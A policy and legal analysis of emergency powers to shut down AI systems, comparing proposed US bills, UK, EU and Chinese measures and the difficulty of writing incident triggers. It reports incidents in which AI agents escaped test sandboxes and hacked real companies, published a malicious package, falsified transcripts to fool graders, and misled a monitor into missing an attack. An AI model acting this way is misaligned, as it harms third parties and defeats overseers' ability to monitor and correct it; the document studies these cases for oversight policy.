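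### What participants lacked in the exercises

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024. The playbook it published in January 2025 is mostly about how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. RAND rehearsed a much worse crisis in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts.

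In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second round was set a week later. By then the government had learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading around the world.

The participants' first problem was attribution. If China had launched the attack, they thought it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, but some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A law could authorize such measures without waiting for attribution.

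The participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down some of them without shutting down all of them. They wanted a plan for finding and disconnecting compromised machines, and said that the country had not done the thinking needed to write one. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response.

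The exercises are good evidence that plans are missing, since even experienced people could not name an adequate one. They are weaker evidence about speed, because a committee with a week between meetings has time to deliberate, and nobody had to choose a measure in ten minutes. Smith and colleagues plan to give future participants ready-made playbooks to criticize, which would test Scarry's argument more directly.

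AI companies also hold rehearsals. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios. But much of the planning she describes concerns the political reaction to a disaster. Executives at several companies expect a major incident and are trying to educate members of Congress now to shape the laws that would follow it. After an AI disaster, the plan ready for a vote may be one that the companies helped write, whereas in 2008 it was the Treasury's.

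### If-then commitments and Anthropic's change of policy

Developers have also planned ahead by making *if-then commitments*. A company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it will put in place if a model has it. The company does not have to forecast when this will happen, because it tests its models and acts on the results. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

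One such threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reached it had to have stronger protection against theft and stronger filters on its answers. In May 2025 Anthropic acted on this commitment despite uncertainty, applying the safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

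These commitments have limits as emergency plans. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and the thresholds differ between companies. The commitments also trigger only the developer's own measures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has specified the state's part, which is to verify what companies report, compel them if necessary and act on what it learns.

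But if-then commitments do show whether advance plans hold when time is not short. Testers can usually measure a model's abilities before its release, so the company has days or weeks to deliberate. Even so, Anthropic gave up the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for outside review.

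Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the world would not be safer if it stopped while its rivals continued. Holden Karnofsky, who had published a case for if-then commitments in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, advocated it. He now thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. He objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

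Anthropic's reason is serious, because a pause by one careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023. The first version of the policy had an emergency clause that allowed looser restrictions if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The company had foreseen an extreme form of competition, so competition was not an exception in Schmitt's sense. The promise failed for a reason closer to Vermeule's objection to Ackerman, that people who set limits on themselves may lack the motive to keep them.

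Anthropic could also change the promise without asking anyone, and it revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Legislators can repeal their own rules too, but they have to vote in public. A law would also bind a company's domestic rivals, which would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave, though developers in other countries could still carry on.

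## Proposed laws that authorize AI emergency measures in advance

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Press reports linked the bill to the OpenAI incident, which the company had disclosed on 21 July. But the sponsors' print is dated 13 July, so the drafters had anticipated this general kind of emergency before the incident was disclosed.

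In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

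### Who has to keep a switch

To be covered by the bill, a company must run an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current US cloud prices. It must also offer that system to others through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

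These tests leave out some dangerous cases. They don't cover a company that keeps its model to itself, because it isn't offering the model to anyone, and one of the two models in the July incident was unreleased. They also don't cover a company in its first year of sales, however capable its model. And as computing gets cheaper, a training run that costs $100 million today will fall below the threshold.

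The homeland security secretary could correct some of this, because the bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. This resembles the quick revision of technical thresholds that Scheuerman's work suggests. AI can change a lot in a year, but Congress would take longer to update the definitions itself.

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary must also consider requiring a wider set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is:

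1. slowing the system, limiting who can use it, or giving it less computing power
2. disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
3. suspending it
4. shutting it down
5. moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Companies would use these measures when there was evidence of a "credible risk", before any incident had occurred. The fifth is the most useful for a hospital that relies on a misbehaving model, because it stops the model while letting the hospital keep operating. But the secretary only has to consider these measures, and could leave them out of the rules.

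The bill doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown. The secretary would publish standards for carrying one out, but these would be voluntary and due three months after the rules that make the shutdown capability compulsory. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly complains that a law can authorize a shutdown in a sentence even though nobody has tested the procedure. Given OpenAI's trouble finding every copy of its research model, an annual drill would probably improve safety more than a larger fine.

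### From an incident to an order

The secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. The four kinds are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control.

The secretary acts through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. If the secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the order may require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must then preserve the model's activity records and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Preserving the weights keeps the measure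 reversible. The company must also tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it has obeyed the order.

The table shows the deadlines for a company that both learns of an incident and receives an order at noon on 1 March.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours from the order | Noon on 3 March |
| The secretary answers | Five days from the petition | 8 March |
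| The company reports the incident | 15 days from becoming aware of it | 16 March |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days from the order | 30 April |

The petition does not suspend the order, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, it is treated as denied. This default is defensible in an emergency, since a missed deadline should not force an overworked department to let a dangerous system restart. But it also means the secretary never has to explain a refusal. The bill does not require the company to petition first, so the company could go to the appeals court on the first day. Because the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, the company would then have to persuade the judges to suspend the order while the case is pending.

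The reporting deadline is the weakest part of the timetable. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, but a company could lawfully wait two weeks before telling the government about a similar one. The secretary can't order a response to an incident the company hasn't reported unless another agency or a victim notices it first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident.

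A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, each day's maximum penalty is more than two weeks' income from the system. But the department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order. The department could not shut the system down itself, so in a crisis that lasts an hour, the response would depend on the company obeying at once, which it probably would if its own model were attacking hospitals.

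### What starts an order and what ends it

The words "has occurred" rule out orders based on a forecast. If testers found that a model could disable a power grid, but it had never tried to, the secretary would have no emergency power over it. This protects companies from speculative orders. It reduces safety less than it seems to, because concealment and interference with a shutdown count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt, and they may come before the damage. But when an attack takes minutes, a secretary who gains the power only afterwards can only limit the harm that follows.

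A person also has to give the order, so the response is pre-authorized but not automated. Three senior officials can confer by telephone in a few minutes if somebody has already told them what is happening, but it might take much longer on a Sunday, when OpenAI's July alert came. Chatham House's recommendations earlier in the year went further by including contingency powers that begin automatically.

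The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, and it doesn't require a vote in Congress. It therefore lacks the automatic lapse that was the best part of Ackerman's escalator. The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. An order issued in an afternoon could last for years unless the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. The sponsors could easily fix this without slowing the first response.

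### The other American bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how to write the missing parts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. Its emergency section lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

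The Kill Switch Act thus allows an order only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before a disaster happens. But the prospective disaster must be much larger than the one required for an order under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, which would have mattered in July.

A FRONTIER order goes through two stages.

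1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal, for up to 90 days more, needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Within ten days of a provisional order, the company can ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The company can see the information behind the order, and the secretary has the burden of justifying it. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once they are met. Congress receives a copy of the order within three days.

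The same official makes each new finding, so a secretary could keep a model closed for more than a year with three renewals. With one exception, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, which could take 45 days. The Kill Switch Act gives the company better access to a court.

The FRONTIER Act also addresses Ackerman's warning about broader powers in older laws. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the emergency section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause. An official could still avoid the FRONTIER clause by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export control.

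Supporters and critics both noticed the emergency section. A commentary on LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, described the act as mainly a bill to let the government see what companies are doing, but now with "a big stick attached". Another, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized the office that would implement the act. Its staff would have to license private auditors, read incident reports, revise the coverage thresholds and advise the secretary on emergency orders. The auditors would help with detection at the largest developers, because they would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, though that is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

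By early December Trahan had revised her bill, and two stronger proposals had joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This allows the decision to be made without time pressure, but it does little about a model that passes its tests and misbehaves later.

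The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described its "targeted emergency authority" as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might recognize an emergency sooner than officials in Washington could. That would help reduce the delay that did the most harm in July. The draft would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, a domestic version of Virilio's idea that governments can slow a danger down instead of trying to keep up with it.

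However, Hashim and colleagues report that the proposal would let the commerce secretary halt models almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would lack much of what is needed to judge whether to do so.

AI companies are also writing bills. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking the release of a dangerous model even harder. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

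### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers may have less power than their American counterparts. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied on companies' voluntary promises. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the centre wanted Britain's planned AI bill to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The centre also wanted regular exercises that include the companies, which the American Kill Switch Act lacks.

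A British amendment proposed in 2026 would instead let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government could then stop a model regardless of who made it, even if the developer was a foreign company that ignored British orders. But a data centre usually runs many customers' systems, so a shutdown would also disrupt systems that mostly had nothing to do with the emergency.

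The European Union already has a law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These product-regulation powers suit a model whose dangers emerge over several weeks, but an attack like July's would be over before the Commission had finished its evaluation.

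China's State Council, the country's cabinet, added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, which help determine how high up the government the response goes. It does not create a separate procedure for shutting down an AI model, and Chinese officials hardly need one, since they have wide emergency powers and close control over domestic companies. The plan mostly specifies who acts and leaves the choice of measures open, which makes it closer to Schmitt's view of emergency law than any of the American bills.

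The table compares the main measures. The FRONTIER row describes the July text.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | What they can do | Duration and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | Order any proportionate action, including a shutdown | No expiry; petition to the secretary, and review by a federal appeals court |
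| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days; hearing, then a federal district court |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Halt a model | Still a discussion draft; the sponsors promise due process |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | None needed, since every release of an advanced model requires approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Withhold approval | Until the regulator approves the model |
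| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK proposal) | An acute incident | Ministers | Demand information, direct companies, restrict access | For the planned AI bill to settle |
| EU AI Act (in force) | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | European Commission | Request changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed term; the provider can respond, then go to the EU courts |
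| National emergency plan (China, in force) | An emergency, graded by severity | State Council or local governments | Use general emergency powers | Until the authorities judge that the danger has passed |

Only MONITOR would settle the question for each model before its release. Under the other measures, an official has to judge the facts during the crisis. None of the measures, including MONITOR, lets software start the response.

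### The case for passing the Kill Switch Act

The supporters' best argument is more for the switch itself than for the power to order its use. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models. If they can't, the authority to order a shutdown is useless. With a working switch, a company's own engineers could also act in the first minutes, before any secretary has heard of the problem.

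Lieu also argues that the government needs "clear authority and process". A month before he introduced the bill, the Commerce Department acted without them. After learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, it imposed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month.

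Posner and Vermeule would expect an executive to respond this way, hurriedly making do with an old law. But an official whose only tool is export control has to use it even when the danger has nothing to do with nationality. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the department could have ordered Anthropic to restrict one capability until the company had repaired the safeguard. The Kill Switch Act might not have helped, because somebody had found a weakness but a covered incident may not have occurred.

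An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, also included emergency powers. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *RTFB*, and Congress did not pass it. The July incident has since given legislators a stronger motive to pass such a law, but Lieu's bill had not left committee by late November.

### Disruption, misuse and public weights

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The House bill requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an actual order only has to be proportionate to the incident. A shutdown might be proportionate to a serious attack and still do more harm than the attack would have done. Adding one sentence to the emergency section would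 require the secretary to weigh both harms before issuing an order.

Only the company can petition or go to court under the bill's procedure, so customers also have no way to object. A hospital that lost its service would have to rely on the company to raise its concerns. The bill provides no compensation.

Other critics fear that officials would use the power for political ends. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and a court can review the decision. But the determination can rest on evidence that only the department and the company have seen, and the bill exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. A company that wins in court after three months may already have lost its customers, so a secretary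 could win large concessions merely by threatening an order. The FRONTIER Act would make that threat less credible, because it requires written findings and places the burden of proof on the secretary.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments had similarly become wary of Washington's control over models used around the world, after the White House abruptly restricted new releases. The day before Lieu introduced his bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. An American order could shut down a service abroad as easily as one in the United States, and the bill does not require advance warning to anyone abroad. Some governments may respond by moving to models they can run themselves.

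The bill can do least about those models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model and run it, and the developer can't switch off the copies. In July, Hugging Face's investigators relied on a model they could run themselves. A criminal group could do the same, and an order to the developer would have no effect on the group's copy. The secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but a wider definition would only impose a duty that the developer could not perform.

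To stop such copies, a government would have to go to the owners of the machines running them, as the British amendment would allow. This could work against copies in large commercial data centres at home, but not against copies in other countries. The same limit would apply if a company's model escaped to rented computers abroad, even if the company had never published the weights.

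## Whether the trigger for an AI emergency can be written in advance

Nearly every power in these bills depends on a phrase, such as "covered incident" or "imminent catastrophic risk", that somebody has to apply to an event. Schmitt thought lawmakers could not define an emergency they had not foreseen. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart worked out more exactly how much general words can settle.

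### Open texture and the application problem

In a 1945 paper, Waismann imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one, because nobody has ever needed to decide. General terms have what Waismann called *open texture*, meaning that they leave some cases undecided however carefully people define them. He distinguished this from the vagueness of a word like "heap", which we could remove by setting a number of grains. Open texture would remain, because nobody can list everything unexpected that might happen.

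Numerical thresholds have the same problem, since lawmakers have to attach them to ordinary words. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a system's unintended conduct counts if it causes at least ten deaths. Suppose a model that schedules surgeries starts delaying some of them, and the hospital records ten more deaths than usual that year. Nobody could tell which patients died because of the delays, and sensible officials could disagree about whether the model had caused any deaths.

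Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Legislators who banned cars to keep the park quiet never considered whether children's fun was worth a little noise, so whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice.

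The *application problem* goes further, because no rule settles by itself whether a given case falls under it. Someone must judge, even when the answer is easy. A second rule about how to apply the first would not help, because someone would have to apply that one too. Some lawyers, whom Hart called rule sceptics, concluded that the law is whatever officials decide, a view close to decisionism.

Hart replied that a case can be doubtful only if other cases are clear. We hesitate to call the toy car a vehicle because it resembles a real car in some ways and differs in others, and that comparison only works if real cars are plainly vehicles. He also distinguished a final decision from an infallible one. A scorer's ruling may be final even when the whole crowd can see it is wrong. If the rule were that a goal is whatever the scorer calls a goal, it would be a different game. Likewise, a secretary's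 shutdown order could remain in force for an afternoon and still be plainly unlawful.

Crocker and Hodges (2018), in *Constitutions, Rule Following, and the Crisis of Constraint*, apply similar reasoning to emergencies. They distinguish between disputes about how a rule applies, general doubt that rules settle anything, and the cynicism of officials who don't care what the rule is. They conclude that scepticism about rules in emergencies is either unwarranted or a cynical device. This may be right as philosophy, but cynical officials are harder to detect when a trigger is full of vague terms.

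Hart's reply shows only that a rule can have a clear core. How large that core is, and whether AI emergencies will fall inside it, depend on how particular triggers are worded and what the incidents look like.

### Numerical rules and standards

One AI trigger was already in force in July 2026. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's requirement of physical or catastrophic harm and its exclusion for safety evaluations.

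Even this fairly precise law leaves room for argument. An incident is reportable, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This rule excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Evidence that some agents had falsified their own records came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after the official gave his answer.

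OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Legislators can fix a trigger that missed a case, but here they learned of the gap only because the case had occurred.

Damage figures also arrive late. During an attack nobody knows whether the damage is $90 million or $110 million, and accountants may need months to find out. Such a threshold works for deciding who must file a report or pay a penalty, but it is a poor trigger for an emergency response.

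Standards catch more cases but leave more to the judgment of the person who applies them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no measure of seriousness to check their data against. They prefer the EU's rules for technical failures at financial firms, which combine several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or losses of €100,000. They also admire the international health rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox, whatever the number of deaths.

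The smallpox approach is promising for AI because its trigger is an event that somebody can observe early. A similar trigger for AI would be "a copy of the model is running on a machine its developer does not control." It would miss many emergencies, but an engineer could apply it in minutes.

### Five break-ins and one definition

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses both numbers and standards. The July intrusion into Hugging Face and four incidents at Anthropic are tests of its wording.

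Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July, and the company disclosed the fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

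- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. In about an hour 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
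- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The table applies the bill's four kinds of covered incident, and then its exclusion, as if the bill had been law.

| Part of the definition | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic's four incidents |
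|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | Not met on the published facts | Not met on the published facts |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Not met on an ordinary reading | Not met on an ordinary reading |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable | Arguable for Mythos 5; no sign of it in the others |
| Loss of control | Probably met | Arguable |
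| Exclusion of structured testing | Arguable, and could defeat every part above | Arguable, and could defeat every part above |

The bill does not define "economic damages" or say whose losses count, so even the damage test, which looks like the simplest, is unclear. No reported loss comes near the $100 million threshold. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, so a company that abandoned such a model after an incident could pass the threshold through its own loss. A court would probably rule that Congress meant harm to others.

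The concealment test applies when a system hides "a capability, intention, or action". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts contained falsified entries, apparently meant to deceive the grading software rather than people. Grading software may not count as a monitor, but investigators rely on the same transcripts.

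Anthropic found that none of its models had tried to hide evidence. But when it later ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated, and the monitor missed the attack. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Whether this amounts to concealing an intention depends on what the model intended. Anthropic's researchers studied the model's internal activity to find out but got only weak evidence, so a secretary could not settle the question in an hour.

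Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it when an incident begins. The bill's drafters could also leave it out and instead ask whether a system had falsified or deleted its records.

### Goals, contexts and tests

The bill defines loss of control as a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI called its agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. On that account, the agents pursued the goal OpenAI gave them, but by the wrong means. METR's evidence, however, suggests that their goal was to tamper with the grading, which OpenAI did not intend. The definition also lists altering safety restrictions without authorization, which fairly describes getting around the network controls. This part is therefore probably met.

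The definition is harder to apply to the Anthropic cases, because the company found no goals beyond the assigned task and its prompts set no limits on where the models could look. Read literally, the definition might not cover a model that breaks into a real company to complete its task. An official could reply that nobody intended an attack on that company, but that would make every bad method a separate goal. A coding assistant that rigs a customer's software tests to pass would then count as out of control, and its developer would have to report it to the secretary.

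The bill's list of examples includes disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context". The bill does not define that phrase, which has two reasonable readings. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as examples of high-stakes settings, and OpenAI's research network would qualify under that list. A company's lawyer would answer that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the specific ones before them, so the context must resemble critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

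Most of this may not matter, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that the event that helped spur the bill might not qualify, because it happened during an internal evaluation.

The answer depends on whether "outside" means outside the activity of testing or outside the test's boundaries. On the first reading, anything a model does during a test run is part of the test, including an attack on a stranger's servers. On the second, the agents were outside the test once they reached the open internet. The bill gives some support to each reading. It defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have escaped is no longer controlled. But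 it also excludes "other structured testing", which suggests that some tests count even without a controlled environment.

The sponsors' purpose favours the second reading. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In an August interview posted by his office (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu gave unauthorized hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a related objection to Hart in 1958, asking whether the ban on vehicles would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but nobody can say whether the rule covers it without considering the rule's purpose.

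Purpose does not settle every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so there was no barrier to internet access for the model to get past, and the model took unauthorized actions online. One more sentence in the bill would deal with all these cases: an occurrence is outside testing if it affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

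### Who would settle the doubtful cases

The company would be the first to decide whether an incident met the trigger, because it would have to recognize the incident before reporting it. The secretary would decide next, and then the appeals court. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so the court could choose between the two readings of "outside". It would be more likely to accept the secretary's account of the facts than the secretary's reading of the statute. Once the court had ruled on a doubtful case, the next secretary would also have a clear answer for similar ones.

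An official with an hour to decide will do better with a trigger based on what an AI system did than with one based on why it did it. The first classification of the cause may be wrong, and a court cannot do much about that. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September it called the models' behaviour misaligned and blamed recklessness and a bias towards believing that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic changed its assessment within weeks, even though no outsider knew the incidents better.

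### Two attempts at common criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to write triggers for international use. They proposed eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order, and tested them on ten incidents. Helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Other incidents have to be severe and spread across borders. Of the ten test incidents, five were classified as "escalate", two as the milder "alert" and three as "discard".

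Many triggers miss harm that builds up from small events. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image would not have met the severity threshold, but the criteria caught the case because they group incidents that share a cause. Grouping could also catch a machine-speed attack in which hundreds of agents each take a step that looks harmless.

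In their view, a trigger needs agreed definitions and data that somebody holds, as well as better wording. For most AI incidents, only the developer sees the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them.

The test also shows the application problem. In one incident, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. The team filed this under loss of control, and the result was an alert, although loss of developer control is supposed to bring immediate escalation. The team also considered novelty as a criterion but rejected it because other criteria already captured what mattered. Schmitt would have objected to that choice most, since he thought novelty was what made a situation an exception.

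*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage, the thresholds at which developers must add safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on extra expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's is based on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

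They propose translating all of these into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model.

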